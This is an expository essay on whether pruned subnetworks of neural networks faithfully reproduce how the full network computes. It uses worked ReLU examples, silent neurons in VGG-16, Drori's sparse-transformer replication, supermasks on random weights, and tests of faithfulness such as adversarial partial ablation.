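A subnetwork can match a unit's response exactly and still produce it from the wrong part of the input. Suppose a unit adds the outputs of two neurons:

f = ReLU(a − 2b) + ReLU(b)

On an input where a = b = 1, the first neuron's sum is −1, so it outputs 0, and the second neuron supplies the whole response of 1. If both connections from b are removed, the first neuron is no longer inhibited and outputs 1, while the second outputs 0. The response is still 1, but it now comes from the neuron that was silent in the full network.

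The change shows up on other inputs. If b rises to 2, the full network's response rises to 2 and the subnetwork's stays at 1. If a rises to 2 instead, the full network's response stays at 1 and the subnetwork's rises to 2. But if the target input set contains only the original input, the subnetwork has zero error in the pruning problem. So does a subnetwork that keeps only the connection from b to the second neuron. The two are equally good solutions to the pruning problem because they are the same size, even though only the latter uses the original route.

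### Silent neurons in VGG-16

Khakzar and colleagues object to subnetworks chosen by pruning because pruning can activate neurons that were inactive in the full network. In a ReLU network, they argue, an active neuron indicates that some feature is present in the image, and an inactive one indicates that it is missing. If a wheel detector is inactive on a photograph of a dog but becomes active after pruning, the subnetwork's response depends partly on a wheel that the full network did not detect.

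Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy method to show that the pruning problem allows solutions in which neurons that were silent in the full network become active. The method scores each neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient, removes the lowest-scoring neurons and repeats. Silent neurons score zero, so they would normally be removed first, but this method may remove only neurons with a nonzero score. The silent neurons therefore stay, and some become active as the method removes the neurons that inhibited them.

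They ran this method on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removing 90% of the neurons for each photograph. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent in the full network. The share was about 8% for distillation guided routing, the gate-training method of Wang and colleagues, when all the gates started open.

The 69% shows that a small subnetwork can rely mostly on neurons that the full network did not use. It is poor evidence that ordinary pruning does this, because the greedy method reached that figure only by reversing the normal treatment of silent neurons. The 8% is better evidence about actual practice, since it comes from a method that researchers had seriously proposed. But it is only a count, so it does not show how much of the response those neurons supply.

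Khakzar and colleagues address this problem by choosing neurons according to how much they contribute to the response in the full network. One version uses the same product of activation and gradient, computed once. Another uses integrated gradients, which multiplies the activation by the average gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Both scores are therefore zero for a silent neuron. A silent neuron's Shapley value, which is the average change in the response when the neuron joins each possible combination of the other neurons in its layer, is also zero. The neuron already outputs zero, so setting it to zero doesn't change what the next layer receives.

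Feature visualisations were also generated with the network restricted to the selected neurons. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons removed, selecting neurons by contribution score produced images that contained figs. The greedy method and gates with random starting values produced images that looked like noise. These are individual examples, but they are consistent with the counts of silent neurons.

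However, Khakzar and colleagues' remedy does not ensure that the selected neurons can produce the response alone. When they use these neurons to explain a photograph, they fix every other neuron at its value in the full network on that photograph, rather than setting it to zero. This preserves the response whichever neurons they select. A researcher who wants a subnetwork that runs without the other neurons still has to delete them, and neurons that were silent in the full network can then become active.

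### Which pruning methods are at risk

One-shot ActGrad is similar to Khakzar and colleagues' remedy. On a single input, a connection into a silent neuron scores zero because no gradient passes back through the neuron, and a connection out of it scores zero because it carries no signal. In the opening example, the connection from b to the second neuron scores 1 and the other two score 0, so the ranking keeps the right connection.

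This protection weakens when the scores come from several inputs. If a second target input has a = 3 and b = 0, the first neuron supplies the whole response of 3. Across both inputs, the connection from a has a total score of 3, and the connection from b to the second neuron has a total of 1. The inhibitory connection from b to the first neuron still has a total of 0, because it leads to a silent neuron on the first input and carries no signal on the second. A subnetwork that keeps only the top connection computes ReLU(a), which gives the correct responses of 1 and 3. Fidelity is perfect, but the response to the first input comes from a neuron that was silent in the full network. Keeping the top two connections is worse, because it raises the response to the first input to 2.

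In a convolutional network, the same thing can happen within one photograph. A filter may be silent at one position and active at another, and each kernel's score is an average over all positions. Pruning can therefore keep the kernels the filter needs to detect a wheel but remove those that silence it over grass, which can make it respond there too. Hamblin and colleagues summed scores over 2,000 photographs in their main experiment, so most filters were probably active somewhere. They do not report how often a silent position became active after pruning.

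FORCE adds a further risk because it recomputes the scores after pruning may have activated silent neurons. In the earlier example with the single input a = b = 1, the first step has to remove one of the two connections that score zero. If it removes the inhibitory one, the first neuron becomes active and the response rises to 2. The connection from a now scores 1, the same as the connection from b to the second neuron. If the next step removes the connection from b, the response returns to 1, but it now comes through the first neuron instead of the second. Hamblin and colleagues, citing Khakzar and colleagues, warn that repeated rescoring might move the response away from the original, but in this example the response matches the original even though the route has changed. FORCE preserved the responses of the units they studied hardly any better than one-shot scores did, so there is little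 reason to accept this risk.

Learned masks run the greatest risk of working differently from the full network, because training rewards any small combination of parts that gives the right output. Starting with open gates probably helps, because silent neurons contribute nothing at first and the penalty can shut their gates before anything activates them. Random starting values instead disturb every layer at once. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues use, should also help somewhat, since an inhibitory node fixed at its average still inhibits the neurons it feeds.

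### A replication of the work on sparse language models

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for this problem in subnetworks extracted with Gao and colleagues' on-off gates. Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks: choosing a pronoun for a named person, choosing one for the first of two named people, and choosing whether to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The main result mostly held up, with sparse models having smaller subnetworks than a dense model on both pronoun tasks but mixed results on the punctuation task. The subnetworks also looked interpretable.

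Drori then gave the method a nonsense task. In the ordinary version of the simpler pronoun task, the model continues a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A subnetwork of about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

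Drori finds the difference in size somewhat reassuring, and it suggests that the real task matches the model's own computation better. But 30 nodes is still very few for a nonsensical task. Part of the nonsense subnetwork may reflect the model's own computation, since the task requires detecting the gender of a name, which the model does anyway. Pruning may have created only the link from gender to the two odd words.

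In one subnetwork for the ordinary pronoun task, an attention head worked differently after pruning. An attention head's query and key channels determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its value channels carry the information it reads. In the full model, the head attended strongly to the name. In the subnetwork, it had no query or key channels, so it attended equally to every token. The head still worked because its remaining value channels were strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. If such a channel is 6 on the name and 0 on five other tokens, the average is 1, which is weak but still indicates the gender. The subnetwork therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

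Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. In a subnetwork for the two-name task, one node indicated the gender of the first name and suppressed the word "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation on the last token did not depend on the first name. In the punctuation task, a node that picked out questions in the subnetwork did not do so in the full model. In a third, less troubling case, a node was negative on female names in the subnetwork and positive on male names in the full model, and otherwise close to zero. It separated the genders in both networks, and subtracting a constant on all names would turn the full model's pattern into the subnetwork's.

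Hamblin and colleagues' diagrams represent each filter with a feature visualisation made in the subnetwork. If pruning has changed what a filter responds to, its visualisation is accurate only for the subnetwork.

Drori's most direct evidence comes from the two-name task. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo. All the prompts used for pruning named one male and one female person, so two rules would give the right answer:

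- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these same-gender prompts, compared with 0.89 on mixed-gender prompts, so it cannot have relied on the second rule alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting subnetworks gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

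These subnetworks do not reflect how the model handles the task as a whole, but the full model may still partly use the second rule. It did slightly worse on same-gender prompts, as expected if the rule had some influence. If so, pruning might have kept a minor part of the computation and discarded the major part. The 100 runs also shared settings that Drori had tuned beforehand, and Drori acknowledges that the runs may be less independent than they appear.

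#### What the replication changes about the original result

Unlike the original method, Drori's replication set removed nodes to zero, which may have made the subnetworks less faithful. Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller subnetworks than mean ablation in nearly every comparison, though a commenter on the post had generally found the opposite in other experiments. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the subnetwork for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. The replication is therefore stronger evidence against learned masks with zero ablation than against the exact method of Gao and colleagues. Hamblin and colleagues also set removed kernels to zero, but they select kernels by ranking them instead of training gates.

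Drori also examined the rescaling of activations, which can amplify whatever signal remains after pruning and had affected the size of Zhang's subnetworks. When Drori fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, the subnetworks had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors improved performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one. Doing so removes one way for a few nodes to replace many, but it does not make the subnetworks reliable.

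Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned subnetworks. In sparse models, including Gao and colleagues' and Drori's, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role, which was not true of dense models. Sparse training may therefore make a network easier to understand even if a learned mask misrepresents how it works.

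### Masks on networks with random weights

Drori had been suspicious of learned masks partly because earlier researchers had used similar ones to make image classifiers work with random weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) started with an untrained network that classified handwritten digits with about 10% accuracy, the same as chance. Removing weights at random did not help. Accuracy rose to nearly 40% when they chose which weights to remove based on what had happened in training and left the rest at their random starting values. A better selection rule raised it to 80%. The same rule reached 24% on CIFAR-10, where chance is also 10%. Zhou and colleagues called masks that beat chance "supermasks".

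These masks contained information from a trained network. Zhou and colleagues also trained masks while leaving the weights random. Their method gives each weight a probability of being present and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. It reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). That paper introduced another way to train masks, which was the first to match a dense network. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used different masks on the same random weights to learn thousands of tasks.

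A random network has not learned to recognise anything, so whatever the subnetwork has learned must come from training the mask. High accuracy after training a mask is therefore not evidence that the full network already computed the answer. A commenter on Drori's post replied that a search through enough scrap metal will eventually find a piece that works as a screw, and that this does not make the shape of a real screw uninformative. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses every subnetwork found by searching, but researchers still have to check whether the full network relies on the subnetwork they found.

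The risk that selection alone produces a match depends on how many subnetworks there are to choose from and how much the chosen one has to match. For AlexNet's conv3:56, there are about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections of 13 kernels, or roughly 2¹⁴⁵. A list of 2,000 yes-or-no responses can take 2²⁰⁰⁰ different forms, so all these selections together could match only a tiny fraction of them. ActGrad also picks kernels by rank, without searching for the selection that matches best. The close match that Hamblin and colleagues found for conv3:56 is therefore very unlikely to result from selection alone, although this does not prove that the subnetwork computes the response the way the full network does.

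Masks over thousands or millions of parts allow many more choices. The nonsense task was also very simple, because the right answer depended only on which of ten names appeared in the sentence. There are only 1,024 ways to assign one of two words to each of ten names, and far more ways to choose 30 nodes from a network.

### Tests of faithfulness

Fidelity on the target inputs cannot distinguish the two routes in the opening example, so a researcher has to measure something else. The easiest option is to run the same inputs through both networks and compare the activations of the parts that remain. In the example, this would show the first neuron going from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. More generally, it would detect silent neurons that have become active, nodes whose meaning has changed and attention heads that no longer attend to the same tokens. For a subnetwork like Hamblin and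 colleagues', a researcher would compare each remaining filter's map with its map in the full network.

Every filter that loses kernels receives a different sum, so some differences are inevitable. Correlation doesn't detect a shift or change of scale, so it makes sense to compare the actual values too. If they barely change, the remaining connections carry nearly the same signals as in the full network, and the removed connections' contributions to those filters must have been small or have cancelled out.

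#### Putting some of the removed parts back

Cancellation is a problem for any test that removes everything outside the subnetwork at once. A second commenter on Drori's post reported similar failures in other work on language models, and argued that in a large enough network one can get almost any result with very few nodes by removing sets of nodes whose effects cancel. The proposed solution is to keep the chosen nodes, remove only some of the others and check whether the response survives. Researchers can choose which nodes to remove at random, or use an adversary, a second optimisation that searches for the most damaging combination.

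The opening example has only three connections into the neurons, so it is possible to try every combination. The full response is 1.

| Connections kept | Response with all others removed | Responses with some or all others restored |
|---|---|---|
| a to first neuron | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| b to second neuron | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| b to both neurons | 1 | 1 |

Keeping only the connection from a fails, as it should. If each of the other two connections is equally likely to be present or absent, the average error is 0.5. Keeping only the original route from b to the second neuron also fails, but its average error is 0.25. The error occurs when the connection from a is present without the inhibitory connection that normally cancels it. Keeping both connections from b passes every time. If an adversary chose which of the other connections were present, the first two choices would have the same error,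 1.

This test therefore detects inhibition that a response depends on, even when the inhibitory connection has a saliency score of zero. Subnetworks that pass it will tend to be larger for the same reason. The test can be too strict if the adversary chooses a new combination for each input, because it can then exploit random noise to make a faithful subnetwork fail. So the commenter requires the adversary to use the same combination for a whole batch of inputs.

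Gao and colleagues' reversed pruning tests whether the full network needs the selected parts. In the example, the full network's response stays at 1 without the connection from a, so the response to this input does not depend on that connection. But the result can mislead when two routes are redundant, since removing either one may have no effect even though the network uses both.

Drori tried a related measurement, ranking nodes by how much the full model's loss rose without them and counting how many of the top 20 or so were in the subnetwork. All the subnetworks Drori checked scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on almost every input, and Drori suspects they act like constant biases that keep later activations in their normal range. A low score might therefore mean that the subnetwork lacks these bias-like nodes, not that it uses the wrong mechanism.

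#### New inputs and repeated extraction

New kinds of input can reveal that a subnetwork follows a different rule from the full network, as the same-gender prompts did. Ordinary held-out examples would have missed the problem, because they would also have named one male and one female person. The new inputs have to be ones for which rules that agree on the target set predict different responses. For a supposed wheel detector, they might include wheels without cars and cars with their wheels hidden.

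Testing an input-specific subnetwork requires more carefully chosen inputs. Hamblin and colleagues' terrier subnetwork is supposed to lose the unit's response to metal cylinders, so this loss is not evidence that it is unfaithful. A better test would use images of terriers in unusual colours or surroundings, which the full network probably processes in the same way as ordinary terrier images. If the unit still responded in the full network but not in the subnetwork, the subnetwork would be missing something that the full network uses for terriers.

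Gao and colleagues tested predictions about the full model on new inputs. Besides the long lists that diluted the model's average signal for opening brackets, they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. As they expected, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss on the original task, because they used the subnetwork to predict a mistake that the pruning had not been trained to reproduce.

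Repeating the extraction with other random seeds would detect an arbitrary choice among several subnetworks that fit equally well. If the resulting subnetworks behave differently on new inputs, they cannot all be faithful. Agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since many of Drori's runs agreed on the wrong rule. One-shot ActGrad has no random starting values, so the equivalent test is to extract the subnetwork again from different photographs of the same kind. Stable scores do not guarantee faithfulness either. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) showed that someone can alter a model so that the scores select different kernels.

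#### Checking the explanation of each part

Even when a subnetwork is faithful, the description of what its parts do can be wrong. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Gao and colleagues discuss, tests the description by swapping activations between inputs. If a node indicates only whether a variable holds a string, replacing its activation on one string with its activation on another should not change the output. If the output does change, the node carries information that the description leaves out. Gao and colleagues' subnetworks passed a version of this test on some tasks but not consistently, and the researchers do not claim that the subnetworks are fully faithful.

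The most direct check is to extract a subnetwork from a network whose mechanism is already known and compare the two. Edge Pruning passed this check on two small compiled transformers. Researchers also use a different kind of tool, cross-layer transcoders, which are learned substitutes for parts of a language model, to trace how the model reaches an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a failure in a small logical model with a known mechanism, where the transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour.

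Drori expected explanations based on these transcoders to be more faithful than learned masks, because their pruning does not directly optimise the model's final loss, but called for someone to check. The toy model shows that avoiding this objective is not enough to ensure faithfulness. Hamblin and colleagues' subnetworks of AlexNet contain only the original connections, and every route passes through each layer in turn, so they cannot skip steps in the same way, though they can still take the wrong route through those layers.
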